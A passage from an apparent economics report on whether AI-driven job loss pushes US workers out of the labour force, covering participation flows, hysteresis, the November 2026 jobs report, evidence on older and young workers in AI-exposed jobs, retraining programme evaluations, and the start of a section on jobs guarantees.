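More people end up outside the labour force in the slack market, even though the unemployed are less likely to give up in any one month, because they stay unemployed longer and have more months in which they could give up. If x is the monthly exit rate and f the monthly job-finding rate, the share of people whose first spell of unemployment ends in withdrawal is x/(f + x). That share is 46% at the October 2026 rates and 53% at the March 2009 rates. It is 56% at the rates in *Labor force status flows by sex, August 2012* (2012), because people were leaving the labour force faster than in 2009 but finding jobs hardly any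 faster.

A single month's figures can be misleading, but October's are close to those for May to October 2026 as a whole, when an average of 25.0% of the unemployed found work each month and 22.5% left the labour force.

The calculation overstates how many displaced workers leave the labour force. Its exit rates cover all unemployed people, including students looking for a summer job, and its return rates cover everyone outside the labour force, most of whom are retired, studying or otherwise don't want a job. In the latest Displaced Worker Survey, only 15.7% of long-serving displaced workers were outside the labour force. Krueger and colleagues find that over a third of unemployed people who leave the labour force are back a month later, though misreporting inflates that figure too.

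If people who had stopped looking returned three times as fast, about 80 of the 1,000 would be outside the labour force after a year in the tight market, and about 100 in the slack one. In this calculation, how quickly people return matters much more than which market they are in.

The table's figure of 670 in work is also too high, because new jobs often end quickly and people's chances of finding work fall the longer they search. Krueger and colleagues found that about 50% of people who had been unemployed only briefly in 2008–12 were in work 15 months later, which is a better guide to a slack market.

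### Places that did not recover

Economists call it hysteresis when a temporary downturn lowers employment or participation long after it has ended. Yagan (2019), in *Employment Hysteresis from the Great Recession*, tested for it by following individual Americans in administrative records. He compared people according to how much unemployment rose between 2007 and 2009 in the area where they lived before the recession. For each extra percentage point of increase, working-age people were more than 0.3 percentage points less likely to be employed in 2015. Someone from an area with a seven-point rise, for example, would be more than one point less likely to have a job than someone from an area with a three-point rise.

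By then, national unemployment was close to normal. In an earlier version of the study, which put the effect at 0.4 points, Yagan concluded that people had left the labour force. He thought either a general loss of skills or persistently weak demand for workers explained the results better than the loss of a particularly good job or of skills useful only to one employer. The effect was larger for older and lower-paid people.

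Yagan calculates that the recession accounts for over half of the age-adjusted fall in US employment between 2007 and 2015. That figure is less certain than the local estimate because it assumes that the difference between hard-hit and lightly hit areas also reflects the recession's effect on the whole country.

Import competition from China did even longer-lasting damage. In *On the Persistence of the China Shock*, Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2021) studied local labour markets from 2000 to 2019. The competition levelled off around 2010, but the places that had faced more of it still had lower employment rates in 2019. Other work made up for little of the loss, with about 86 fewer people in work for every 100 factory jobs that disappeared relative to the population. Few people moved away, apart from immigrants and adults under 40. Autor and colleagues found similar effects where coal mining had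 declined, though not of the same size.

A town's employment figures can improve without its displaced workers regaining their old standard of living. According to *How the China trade shock impacted U.S. manufacturing workers and labor markets* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2025), the number of jobs in the affected places eventually recovered, but mainly because young adults and immigrants took jobs in services such as health care and retail. Former factory workers filled few of those jobs.

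AI displacement might resemble the China shock more than an ordinary recession, because the old jobs may not return. But factory closures hurt most in places that relied on one industry and had few college graduates, unlike the large cities where many office workers live.

### Disability benefits and early retirement

Some people who leave the labour force move on to benefits that make a return unlikely. In the US, few people who receive disability insurance ever go back to work. The programme covers people whose health prevents them from doing substantial work for at least a year. Applicants can wait many months for a decision, and taking a job in the meantime can ruin the claim. A 58-year-old with a bad back might manage in a desk job he knows well, then apply when he loses it and nobody will hire him. His health has not changed, but his chance of finding another job has fallen, so the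 benefit has become the better choice.

*The China Shock* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2016) reports that workers in industries exposed to Chinese imports became more likely to receive disability benefits. Government payments in the affected places rose modestly, mostly through Social Security and Medicare, the programmes for retired and disabled people. Yagan finds that disability insurance replaced little of the income people lost after 2007–09. Some displaced workers therefore leave the workforce long-term on disability benefits, but these benefits don't explain most of the fall in employment.

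Early retirement is open to more people. Americans can claim a Social Security pension from age 62, but it is up to 30% smaller for life than if they wait until 67. Someone due $2,000 a month at 67 would get $1,400 at 62. If claimants go back to work before full retirement age, the government withholds part of their pension once their earnings pass a limit. It later raises the pension to make up for this, but they gain less from working in the meantime.

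After the pandemic, older workers came back more slowly than others. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, participation among people aged 55 and over fell from 40.3% in late 2019 to 38.8% in late 2022, while the rate for ages 25 to 54 was half a percentage point below its late-2019 level. The Bureau cites research that attributes part of the overall shortfall to extra retirements. Not all of these people had been displaced. Some feared infection, and some had done well from rising house and share prices. The 55-and-over population was also getting older on average.

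### The recoveries before 2020 and after 2021

The participation rate of people aged 25 to 54 is a better test than the total rate, because few of them are retired or in full-time education. It fell from about 83% in 2007 to about 81% in 2015, then recovered to 82.9% by late 2019 as unemployment kept falling, although many economists had feared that the loss was permanent. Between the spring of 2015 and the end of 2019, the number of discouraged workers fell from 680,000 to 304,000, and the number of people outside the labour force who wanted a job fell from 6.1 million to 4.8 million.

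Yagan's results stop in 2015, when participation was at its lowest, so some of what he found may have been a very slow recovery, not permanent damage. But the national rebound does not show that the same people came back, because the rate covers only people aged 25 to 54. Everyone aged 43 to 54 in 2007, or 12 of the 30 years of age in the group, had aged out by 2019, and younger people had taken their places. A displaced worker who was 50 in 2008 and never worked again would have no effect on the 2019 rate.

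The labor market recovered much faster after the pandemic than after the Great Recession. The share of the unemployed who had been out of work for at least 27 weeks reached about 45% in 2010 and was still above 20% in 2018. After the pandemic, it reached nearly 42% in the spring of 2021 but fell to 19% by the summer of 2022. Labor force participation among people aged 25 to 54 passed its pre-pandemic level in 2023.

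This is an encouraging sign of what a tight labour market can do, but the pandemic was a favourable case. Of the 17.7 million people unemployed in spring 2020 because they had lost a job or finished a temporary one, 14.6 million were on temporary layoff and expected to go back. An employer that has replaced its clerks with software has no reason to recall them.

### Why participation recovers late

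*Maximum Employment and the Participation Cycle* (Hobijn and Şahin, 2021) argues that when layoffs rise and hiring falls, more people leave the labour force because more people are unemployed. Unemployed people are always much more likely to leave than people with jobs. In October 2026, 21.9% of the unemployed left, compared with 3.0% of the employed. The number leaving can therefore rise in a recession even if nobody becomes discouraged or changes their attitude to work.

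At those rates, moving a million people from employment to unemployment would add about 190,000 exits from the labour force in the following month. This reverses only when unemployed people find jobs and keep them, because they are then less likely to leave the labour force. Participation therefore recovers after unemployment does. In the summer of 2021, Hobijn and Şahin expected most of the pandemic's fall in participation to reverse with this delay, and for people aged 25 to 54 it did. Eusepi and Sahin, in *Assessing Maximum Employment*, also conclude that steadier employment drives the recovery in participation more than new entry into the labour force does.

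On this account, a fall in participation a year or two after a wave of layoffs is not yet evidence of lasting damage. But the delay in recovery hurts the groups that lose the most jobs, whose participation also falls furthest. The account also assumes that hiring picks up. If AI kept the job-finding rate low in some occupations after a recession ended, more of their former workers would keep leaving the labour force.

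The gap between 21.9% and 3.0% arises partly because many unemployed people are only loosely attached to work and would probably have left the labour force even with a job. Being laid off probably doesn't make a bookkeeper with 20 years' service seven times as likely to leave.

### When a partner starts looking

Job loss can also bring people into the labour force. If one partner loses a job, the other partner's earnings matter more, so that partner's V rises. Someone who had been at home with children may start applying for jobs, and someone working part-time may ask for more hours. Economists call this the added worker effect.

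The flow data fit this but don't prove it. In March 2009, 2.55 million Americans moved from outside the labour force into unemployment, compared with 1.81 million in October 2026, even though far fewer people were outside the labour force in 2009. Some of the 2009 group must have been partners of people who had lost their jobs, but others were graduates or people resuming a search they had recently dropped. In a good labour market, more of them would have gone straight into a job without counting as unemployed.

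If a displaced worker leaves the labor force and their partner enters it, the participation rate stays the same, so it doesn't show the withdrawal or the lost income. For example, if the displaced worker earned $60,000 and the partner finds a job at $30,000, the household's earnings fall by half, but the number of people in work is unchanged.

This kind of insurance works less well in a downturn, when families need it most. A partner who keeps looking has an 84% chance of finding a job within six months at the October 2026 job-finding rate, but only a 68% chance at the March 2009 rate. The chance would be lower still if both partners did office work that employers are handing to AI.

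## Is AI already pushing people out of the labour force?

There is no clear sign so far that AI is pushing people out of the labour force in the United States. The official count of the labour force fell by about a million in the year to November 2026, but a change in population estimates more than accounts for the fall. People in occupations exposed to AI still leave the labour force less often than people in other occupations. The most worrying evidence is that workers aged 55 and over in exposed jobs have become more likely to be out of work a year later.

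### The November 2026 jobs report

US employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, when economists had expected them to add about 90,000. The government also cut 78,000 jobs from its earlier estimates for September and October, according to PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). Unemployment fell to 4.0%, while the labour force shrank by 178,000 and the participation rate fell by 0.1 percentage points to 61.8%, according to Xinhua's *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026).

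The number of people who want a job but are not looking for one has not risen over the past year. It should have risen if many people were giving up on finding work. The table compares the latest figures with those for November 2025, which come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) and Carbonaro (2026), *What the latest jobs report means for workers in 2027*.

| Measure | November 2025 | Latest |
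|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rate | 4.5% | 4.0% (November 2026) |
| Unemployed | 7.8 million | 6.9 million (November 2026) |
| Outside the labour force but want a job | 6.1 million | 6.0 million (October 2026) |
| Marginally attached | 1.8 million | 1.6 million (October 2026) |
| Discouraged | 651,000 | 448,000 (October 2026) |

The fall in discouraged workers is less impressive than it looks because nearly all of it came in December 2025, when the Bureau of Labor Statistics recorded a drop of 183,000. The number has barely changed since.

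The share of unemployed people who have been looking for work for at least 27 weeks has risen because short-term unemployment has fallen. The economist Guy Berger (2026) reports in *BLS Jobs Report Recap (November)* that this share was 28.0%, or about 1.9 million people, the highest since December 2021. In February the number was also 1.9 million, but the share was 25.3%, according to Fed Prime Rate's *Jobs Employment Situation February 2026* (2026). Berger therefore calls the increase a false signal, and he is right that it does not show a worsening labour market. But the long-term unemployed have gained little from the fall in unemployment.

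### The missing million

Rainey reported that the labour force had shrunk by a million over the year. That comparison mixes two sets of population estimates. BLS scales up its monthly household survey to match the Census Bureau's population estimates. It adopts new estimates every January but does not revise the earlier months.

New population estimates made an unusually large difference to the labour force figures in January 2026. BLS's *Adjustments to Household Survey Population Estimates in January 2026* (2026) applied the new estimates to December 2025 and compared the results with the published ones. The adult population was only 231,000 smaller, but the labour force was 1.4 million smaller and the participation rate was 0.4 percentage points lower. This was because the new estimates had fewer men aged 25 to 54, most of whom work, and more women aged 65 and over, most of whom don't.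 The differences came from the Census Bureau revising its population estimates back to April 2020, not from people leaving their jobs.

BLS also publishes a series that spreads the correction over the earlier months. Using this series, Berger finds that the labour force grew by 337,000 in the year to November 2026, down from more than a million the year before.

This also helps explain why unemployment fell over the year. The number of unemployed people, which the new estimates hardly changed, fell by about 900,000. If the labour force grew by about 300,000 at the same time, roughly 1.2 million more people were in work. People leaving the labour force may explain the fall in unemployment in November, but not the fall since November 2025.

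Even the growth of 337,000 is provisional. The population figures for August 2025 to December 2026 are projections, so the estimated size of the labour force depends partly on a forecast of migration. Berger warns that the next set of estimates could show a fall instead.

### Retirement, immigration and weak hiring

Participation also fell during 2026 on the new population estimates, from 62.0% in February to 61.8% in November. In an adult population of about 275 million, a 0.2-point drop equals about 550,000 people, although rounding alone means the drop could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.3 points.

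Marketplace's *Unemployment falls to 4% — but not because there’s more jobs* (2026) attributes the smaller labour force to retirements and slower immigration, among other reasons. Retirement lowers the participation rate because retirees still count in the adult population. Slower immigration reduces growth in both the labour force and the population, so it explains slow labour force growth better than it explains a falling participation rate, though it may lower the rate slightly because many immigrants are of working age.

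Weak hiring or AI could also be pushing people out of the labour force. If either were doing so on a large scale, it should show up among people aged 25 to 54, few of whom are retired. According to Berger, 80.7% of this age group had a job in November, the same as in October.

A slow decline in participation would not necessarily point to AI, because men's participation was already falling before generative AI. About 95% of men aged 25 to 54 were in the labour force around 1970 and about 88% in 2015, according to the economist Remy Levin in Marketplace's *Why are so many men opting out of the labor force?* (2026). Levin suggests that young men who keep reading online that there will be no jobs may see no point in looking for one. If so, AI could lower participation without displacing anyone, but his suggestion is conjecture.

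### Near full employment or hidden weakness?

Economists interpreted the November report differently. Carl Weinberg of High Frequency Economics thinks the economy is at or near full employment, with few people left to hire. Baker (2026), in *Six Takeaways from the November Jobs Report*, is less enthusiastic but also unworried. He puts normal job growth at 30,000 to 60,000 a month with net immigration near zero, and the average for the last three months was 47,000. If that range is normal, an occasional month of job losses is noise.

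On the other side, Gould, in *A weakening labor market*, argues that unemployment fell for the "wrong" reasons, because workers left the labour force. Heather Long of Navy Federal Credit Union describes a "low hire, low fire" economy with little movement between jobs. Demos' *Unemployment Is Down* makes a similar argument about July, when unemployment edged down while the labour force lost 264,000 people, and finds that participation has fallen faster among Black women than overall. (Monthly figures for smaller groups are volatile.)

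Wolfers (2026), in *Hiring Has Stalled. Why Is Unemployment Falling?*, found only one other quarter since 2000 in which job growth was this weak and unemployment still fell. He suspects that a shrinking population explains the current combination.

Some other figures can help to separate the two readings.

| Figure | If employers are running out of workers | If people are giving up | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|
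| Growth in hourly pay | Fast | Slow | 3.0% over the year, with inflation at 3.7% |
| Share of people aged 25–54 in work | High or rising | Falling | 80.7%, unchanged on the month |
| Monthly job-finding rate | High or rising | Low or falling | About 26% in October |
| People who want a job but are not looking | Few | Rising | 6.0 million, against 6.1 million a year earlier |

Pay is the biggest problem for Weinberg's reading, because employers who were short of workers would have to offer more. Baker sees some evidence that pay growth is picking up, especially for low-wage workers. The other three rows are evidence against the idea that large numbers of people have given up looking for work. The job-finding rate is far above the 17% of March 2009 and close to the 2012–26 average in Ahn and Carollo's data. The figures fit a labour market with few layoffs and few new workers better than they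 fit a boom or a hidden slump.

None of these figures can identify AI as a cause. For that, researchers need to compare people in more and less exposed jobs.

### Who leaves the labour force from exposed jobs?

In *AI and Jobs* (2025), the Economic Innovation Group sorted workers by AI exposure and checked whether they were still in the labour force a year later. The share who had left was lowest among the most exposed workers and had been roughly flat since 2022.

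Ahn and Carollo, whose data run to May 2026, also find that more exposed workers leave the labour force less often, whether they were previously employed or unemployed. This difference existed before generative AI and probably reflects the kind of people who do office work, so it is not evidence that AI keeps people in the labour force. If AI were pushing people out, we would expect the gap to have narrowed since ChatGPT's release.

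One of Ahn and Carollo's results hints that AI may be pushing people out of the labour force. After the pandemic, participation dropped among workers in the quarter of jobs with the highest AI adoption, and fewer of those outside the labour force were returning. But the timing fits the pandemic at least as well as it fits AI. The result also relies on guesses about occupations, because the survey does not record one for many people outside the labour force, and Ahn and Carollo acknowledge that how they fill these gaps affects the participation figures.

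It would help to know how labour force participation in each exposure group has changed after adjusting for the business cycle. In the introduction to the July 2026 version of their paper, they say they will discuss trend participation, but in the final section they estimate only the natural rate of unemployment.

### Older workers in exposed jobs

Workers near retirement can leave the labour force most easily, and newspapers have reported on some who retired early because they did not want to learn to use AI. *Are the Careers of Older Workers Being Cut Short by AI?* (Sanzenbacher, 2026) tests whether this is happening more widely. It uses the Current Population Survey to follow employed people aged 55 and over for a year and see whether they are still working.

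He gave each worker's occupation an exposure score from 0 to 100, based on three earlier measures, including the Eloundou scores. He then compared people first interviewed after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 with people whose whole year of observation fell before it, going back to 2014. He left out anyone whose second interview fell between March 2020 and December 2021, because the pandemic would have distorted the result. He also adjusted for differences in education, pay, family circumstances and other characteristics.

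The table shows the effect, in percentage points, of an exposure score one standard deviation (18 points) higher. The first column of numbers is the difference before ChatGPT, and the second is the change in that difference since.

| Status a year later | Difference before ChatGPT | Change since ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Not working | −0.55 | +0.50 |
| Unemployed | −0.03 | +0.28 |
| Outside the labour force | −0.54 | +0.28 |
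| Retired (also counted in the row above) | +0.11 | +0.02 |

Before ChatGPT, older workers in jobs exposed to AI were less likely than similar people to have stopped working a year later. That difference has almost disappeared. In Sanzenbacher's model, exposure raises the predicted share of computer programmers aged 55 and over who are not working a year later from 8.7% to 11.1%. The share rises from 9.9% to 12.1% for accountants, but only from 13.5% to 13.7% for painters. Programmers are still less likely to stop working than painters, whose job is harder on the body.

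Sanzenbacher concludes that some of the extra exits are into unemployment, and finds no significant increase in people leaving the labour force. But both estimates are +0.28. The estimate for leaving the labour force is less precise, so its lack of significance is not evidence that older workers are staying in the labour force. The estimate for retirement is close to zero, which gives little support to the idea that exposed workers are rushing to retire.

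The study does not prove that AI caused the change, because anything else that hurt older office workers after 2022, such as higher interest rates, would look the same in the data. Sanzenbacher notes that cuts in government research spending could exaggerate the result, and that hiring by AI start-ups could hide some of the damage. He also counts estimates as statistically significant at the 10% level, which is more lenient than the usual 5%.

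Ahn and Carollo find something similar with a different method. They looked at the previous work of unemployed people who had permanently lost their jobs. Among those aged 55 to 64 with a degree, the share from jobs high in both AI exposure and adoption rose from about 39% in 2022 to about 56% in 2025–26. The risk of losing such a job may not have risen by as much, because the share would also rise if fewer people were losing other kinds of jobs.

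A one-year follow-up may also be too short to show retirement. Sanzenbacher cites earlier research that losing a job often leads to early retirement, and displaced workers tend to search for a while before they give up. A programmer unemployed at 61 may keep applying for jobs for a year and then claim a pension at 62. If so, some of the unemployment Sanzenbacher found will later turn into exits from the labour force.

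### Where did the missing young workers go?

Job gains in other occupations have offset most of the fall in young Americans' employment in occupations exposed to AI. The figures in the payroll study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues imply that workers aged 22 to 25 gained about four jobs in other occupations for every six they lost in the more exposed ones.

This does not mean that four of every six would-be programmers found other jobs, because the people who gained work may not be the ones who missed out on programming jobs. It also does not show whether the new jobs are as good, since a graduate who wanted to be an analyst but works full-time in a warehouse counts as fully employed.

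The other two of the six could be studying, unemployed, or neither studying nor looking for work. They could also be working part-time or for firms outside the payroll data. The evidence on unemployment is mixed. Fairlie and Wu found no jump in unemployment among recent graduates in the summer of 2026. However, the Roosevelt Institute's *The AI Job-Pocalypse Hasn’t Happened* (2026) finds that unemployment among the youngest people with advanced degrees has risen since early 2022 in a way not seen in any other age and education group. The samples are small, and the institute points out that federal hiring freezes and delayed research grants may matter more to new PhDs than layoffs at technology companies.

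Atkinson and Yamco found that fewer young people are moving straight from outside the labour force into a job, so some are probably staying outside it for longer. Many of these people would have been students, but the result does not show whether they have stayed in education or are neither working nor studying.

The Danish and Swedish studies, which found smaller declines among young workers in exposed occupations, also don't show what happened to people who didn't get these jobs. They count only the people who have them.

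Participation figures don't distinguish between students outside the labour force and people who are neither working nor studying. Someone who takes a master's degree because firms are not hiring will be looking for work in a year or two, alongside newer graduates. But the longer someone goes without either work or study, the harder they may find it to start.

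## Does retraining help displaced workers?

Retraining has worked best when trainers chose the courses together with employers, and its effect also seems to depend on whether firms are hiring when people finish. Ordinary government-funded training in the United States has had more mixed results. Nearly all the evidence comes from people who lost their jobs before generative AI could have caused it, although one large study looks separately at workers from occupations exposed to AI.

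### Trainees from exposed occupations

The US government pays for job training under the Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act. In *How Retrainable Are AI-Exposed Workers?*, Hyman, Lahey and colleagues (2025) studied people who left these programmes between 2012 and 2023. They compared each trainee with a similar person who had received only job-search help. In the nine months after the programme, trainees from occupations exposed to AI earned about $1,470 a quarter more than their matches (in 2010 dollars), a gain of about 14%. Trainees from less exposed occupations gained about a third more.

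"Exposed" here means above the median on a 2018 score, older than the Eloundou scores, of how well machine learning could do an occupation's tasks. The most common exposed jobs in the data were customer service representative, cashier and office clerk. Karen Ni, one of the researchers, says in Harvard Gazette's *AI took your job — can retraining help?* that the trainees had earned about $40,000 a year on average and could have lost their jobs for any reason, such as an office closing. She warns against concluding that everyone should go on a training programme.

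Trainees who aimed for occupations highly exposed to AI gained $1,039 a quarter, 29% less than the average for trainees who came from exposed occupations. Hyman and colleagues call the target occupations "AI-intensive", but the label covers any highly exposed job, so it can include office clerks. Some trainees are in both groups, so the 29% difference does not compare two separate kinds of training.

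Hyman and colleagues also estimate that 25% to 40% of occupations are "AI retrainable". An occupation qualifies if people who left it and went through training moved, on average, to work that was better paid and more exposed to AI. Legal, computer, and arts and media occupations rank highest. Such moves raised workers' pay in the years up to 2023, but they are riskier now. A paralegal who retrained as a programmer, for example, would have joined the occupation with the highest observed exposure to AI.

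### Would the trainees have done better anyway?

Comparing displaced workers who retrain with those who don't can exaggerate the benefit of retraining. If an employer lays off two clerks and only the more ambitious one signs up for a course, she would probably have earned more than her colleague without it. The timing of enrolment can also mislead, because people often enrol after an unusually bad few months, when their pay would have partly recovered anyway.

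To deal with this, Hyman and colleagues matched people who left the programmes in the same year and came from the same broad occupation, with a similar level of exposure. They then chose the closest match on age, sex, education, benefits and location. Reassuringly, the two groups had similar earnings before the programme, although the researchers had not matched on earnings. Caseworkers also decide who gets training, so enrolment does not depend only on motivation, but they may well pick the applicants who look most likely to succeed.

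The study also uses only about 108,000 of 1.67 million training records. Just 22% of the records included the occupations it needed, and other exclusions reduced the sample further. Hyman and colleagues find that the people they left out were similar in most respects to those they kept.

In *Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?*, Jacobs and Canedy (2026) analysed about 23 million records from the same federal system, but they are reluctant to draw conclusions about the effects of training. Before enrolling, trainees had earned roughly half as much as other participants. Three quarters of trainees earned more afterwards, but Jacobs and Canedy think much of the increase was probably a return to normal pay.

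### Does training work better when jobs are plentiful?

Hyman and colleagues (2025) find that most of the gains from retraining came in the most recent years they studied, when the labour market was tightest. They suggest this is because firms short of applicants consider people they would normally pass over, and a training certificate then counts for more.

A revised version with data up to 2024 makes this explanation less convincing. Hyman and colleagues report that exposed workers' gains rose from about $1,000 a quarter before 2020 to $3,000 by 2022–24, while less exposed workers' gains were high throughout. A tight labour market should have helped both groups. The researchers attribute the rise mainly to exposed workers moving into less exposed occupations.

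In *What Works?*, Card, Kluve and Weber (2015) reviewed 207 evaluations of training, job-search help and subsidised jobs from around the world. They found that these programmes tend to have larger effects when growth is slow and unemployment is high.

The evidence for that finding is limited. Across all countries, the link with economic growth is only marginally significant, and the link with unemployment is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The link with growth is much stronger in the four countries with the most data, where the effect on employment is about 10 points larger when growth is three percentage points slower. But of the 200 estimates from those countries, 147 are German and only 16 are American, and the German result relies mainly on programmes that began during the slow growth of the early 2000s.

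The two papers also measure different things.

| | Hyman and colleagues | Card and colleagues, four-country result |
|---|---|---|
| Country | United States | Mostly Germany |
| Typical participant | Applicant whom a caseworker approved for training | Person on unemployment benefits, often required to attend |
| Outcome | Earnings | Chance of having a job |
| Time since the programme | Up to nine months | Up to about three years |
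| When they measure the economy | When people leave | While people are taking part |

Programmes might look more effective in a recession because more people with good work records lose their jobs and enrol. Card and colleagues accept this as a possible explanation for their result.

The choice of outcome could matter too. In a slump, the main benefit of a course may be getting a job at all, but Hyman and colleagues' main sample misses this benefit because it includes only people with earnings in every quarter they observed. This probably isn't the whole explanation, since they got nearly the same result without that restriction.

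Timing is the best explanation for the two papers' different results. Card and colleagues find that training raises participants' employment by only about 2 percentage points in the first year after the programme, but by 6.6 points in the second. People on a course have less time to look for work, so they start behind and catch up later. Programmes also work particularly well when people enrol in a downturn and finish in a recovery. Someone who enrolled in 2020 and finished in 2022 would fit both papers, because they would have trained when jobs were scarce and looked for work when jobs were plentiful.

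Retraining may help displaced workers more if they start a course during a recession and finish it after the recession ends. For workers displaced by AI, this timing helps only if the recovery brings back hiring in the occupation they trained for.

### Moving ahead in the queue

Programmes might also look better in a recession because trainees take jobs that other applicants would have got. Suppose 100 people are competing for 30 jobs, and half of them get training. Without it, each half would have filled 15 of the jobs. With it, the trained half fills 20 and the untrained half fills 10. An evaluation would show that 40% of trainees got work compared with 20% of the others, an apparent gain of 20 percentage points, even though the total number of people hired is still 30. This is less of a problem when workers are scarce, because a trainee may fill a job that would otherwise have stayed vacant.

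Comparing participants with non-participants cannot detect this. Card and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in the evaluations they review and cite a French experiment as an exception.

*Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?* (2013), by Bruno Crépon, Esther Duflo and colleagues, reports an experiment that offered young, educated job seekers help finding a job. The researchers randomly assigned each of 235 local areas a share of eligible people to be offered help (none, a quarter, half, three quarters or all), then randomly chose which individuals would get the offer. This let them compare two groups who were not offered help: people in areas where many others were offered it, and people in areas where nobody was.

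After eight months, people offered the help were more likely to have a stable job. But the advantage was temporary and came partly at the expense of those who were not offered it, especially where the labour market was weak or where they competed mainly with other educated workers. The programme brought very little net benefit.

These job seekers resemble the graduates whom AI may be keeping out of office jobs. But the French programme helped people look for work and didn't teach them a trade. A course that prepares people for jobs employers can't fill should take fewer jobs from other job seekers. If it prepares them for the same few office vacancies as everyone else, the French result is more likely to apply.

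### What randomised trials of training found

The best test of American government programmes is a national experiment described in Mathematica's *Providing Public Workforce Services to Job Seekers*. Between November 2011 and April 2013, researchers randomly assigned people at job centres in 28 areas to one of three groups. One group could use only basic services, such as job listings. Another could also get individual help from staff, and the third could get that help and apply for government-funded training. The restrictions lasted 15 months, and more than 34,000 people took part.

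Mathematica reports that individual help raised earnings by $3,300 to $7,100 per person, or 7% to 20%, over the two and a half years of follow-up, depending on the source of the earnings data. Access to funded training brought no clear further gain in that time. Jacobs and Canedy write that ten-year evaluations also suggest the training did not improve outcomes.

This result is disappointing, but the courses may still have helped the people who took them. Some people in the third group never trained, while some in the other groups paid for courses in other ways. If access to funding led an extra 10 people in 100 to train, and each of them gained $1,470 a quarter, average earnings in the group would rise by only $147 a quarter, which an experiment could easily miss. Most participants joined in 2012, when US unemployment was around 8%, so the weak result fits the small gains that Hyman and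 colleagues found for the years before 2020 better than the idea that training works best in a slump.

Sector-based programmes have done much better. They train people for jobs in one industry that is hiring, and usually design the course with employers. *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (Katz, Roth and colleagues, 2021) reviewed randomised trials of such programmes for low-wage workers and found earnings gains of 12% to 34% after training. The gains came from getting people into better-paid industries and occupations. J-PAL's *Sectoral Employment Programs as a Path to Quality Jobs* adds that the gains lasted in trials with longer follow-up.

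These programmes screen applicants. The trials compare only people who passed the screening, so the comparison is fair, but the results may not apply to people who would have failed it. Results also vary between providers. *Long-Term Effects of a Sectorial Advancement Strategy* covers WorkAdvance, a trial with 2,564 people and four providers. Over the first three years, only some of the providers raised earnings, and only in some of those years.

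Employers are involved in very little federal training. Jacobs and Canedy report that in 2023–24 less than 10% of it was paid on-the-job training and 2% was apprenticeships. Apprenticeships had the best outcomes in the data, but Jacobs and Canedy could not rule out that apprentices were stronger candidates to begin with.

### Workers who lost their jobs to imports

Trade Adjustment Assistance is the closest precedent for a retraining programme aimed at one cause of job loss. It offered training and extended unemployment benefits to Americans displaced by foreign trade, until the government stopped approving new petitions in 2022. Benjamin Hyman's *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (2018) uses the fact that some officials approved petitions more readily than others, so two similar groups of workers could get different decisions depending on who handled their case.

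Workers whose petitions succeeded earned about $50,000 more in total over the next ten years. They earned less at first, while they were training, and their yearly advantage had disappeared by the end of the decade. The benefits also gave people more time to look for a suitable job, so the programme's effect is not due to training alone.

A similar program for workers displaced by AI would be harder to run. Officials could check whether imports had risen in a factory's industry, but it is much less clear how they would establish that someone had lost their job because of AI. Employers' explanations are unreliable, and workers often don't know whether AI was the reason.

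### Costs and how long they take to recover

The federal courses themselves are fairly cheap. Jacobs and Canedy report that about 200,000 people a year receive training vouchers at a total cost of $500 million, or $2,500 each. Individual help from staff costs less. The Adult and Dislocated Worker programmes, which provide both, spend about $1.8 billion on 7 million job seekers, or roughly $260 each, though many use only the basic services.

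The main cost to trainees is the pay they forgo while training. Trainees in Hyman and colleagues' study stayed in the programme one or two quarters longer than their matches. Someone who could otherwise have earned $11,000 a quarter, about what exposed trainees used to earn, would give up $11,000 to $22,000. Recovering that amount plus the cost of the voucher would take roughly two to four years at a gain of $1,470 a quarter, or one to two years at the $3,000 gain of 2022–24. These estimates assume that the gain lasts, which nine months of data cannot confirm.

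People give up less pay to train during a slump, because fewer of them would have found a job otherwise. Well-paid workers, such as a software developer who could be back at work earning $30,000 a quarter, give up far more by spending six months on a course. Hardly any of the people in these studies earned that much.

### What if the new job is automated too?

Retraining usually doesn't take people far from the work they did before. Among federal participants with enough data, 45% returned to the same industry and 27% to the same occupation, though only about 5% of participants train. Among trainees, only 39% moved to jobs with fewer routine mental tasks and 29% to jobs with fewer routine manual tasks.

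The most common job after training was truck driver, at 16% of trainees, followed by registered nurse at 5% and licensed practical nurse at nearly 5%. A language model can't drive a truck, but several companies are developing driverless trucks. A driver who takes three years to recover the cost of the course and loses the job after four will have gained little from it. Nursing looks safer because much of it is physical care and the law requires a licence, but the training takes longer.

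Moving to less routine work doesn't necessarily help either. Jacobs and Canedy point out that a worker can leave a routine job for one that is more exposed to AI. A cashier who becomes a junior analyst makes this kind of move. Per Scholas, one of the WorkAdvance providers, trained people for IT support, where language models can now do some of the work.

The evidence so far favours training for jobs less exposed to AI, but it comes from a period when fairly few people made that move. If a recession and AI displaced several hundred thousand office workers and most of them trained for the same health care and transport jobs, they would compete with each other and with the people already working in them. Pay in those jobs could fall, and the gains from retraining would be smaller than in Hyman and colleagues' data.

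It is too early to tell whether retraining schemes set up in 2025 or 2026 help people displaced by generative AI. Card and colleagues find that the benefits of training become clear in the second year after it ends, and none of these schemes can have results for that year yet. The nearest evidence comes from Hyman and colleagues, who attribute a smaller part of the recent rise in gains to courses that teach skills useful alongside AI in the revised version of their study of exposed workers. Employers are also retraining their own staff, but the New York Fed's survey does not show whether those workers kept their jobs.

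## Would a jobs guarantee keep displaced workers in work?

A jobs guarantee would probably keep displaced workers in work for as long as it employed them. It is less certain that they would find ordinary jobs afterwards, and hardly any of the evidence concerns office workers. A jobs guarantee is a public commitment to offer paid work to anyone in a defined group who wants it. Unlike retraining, which helps only if employers have vacancies when the course ends, it does not depend on vacancies.

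### How the schemes differ

A government that sets up a jobs guarantee has to decide who qualifies, what the work is, what it pays, how many hours it involves and how long it lasts. It also has to decide who will run the scheme, such as councils, charities, private firms or a national agency. The main schemes differ widely on these points.

| Scheme | Who could join | Pay and hours | Work | Length |
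|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marienthal, Austria, 2020–24 | Residents unemployed for nine months or more | Minimum wage for the occupation, full or part time | Local projects or subsidised jobs with ordinary employers | Up to three years |
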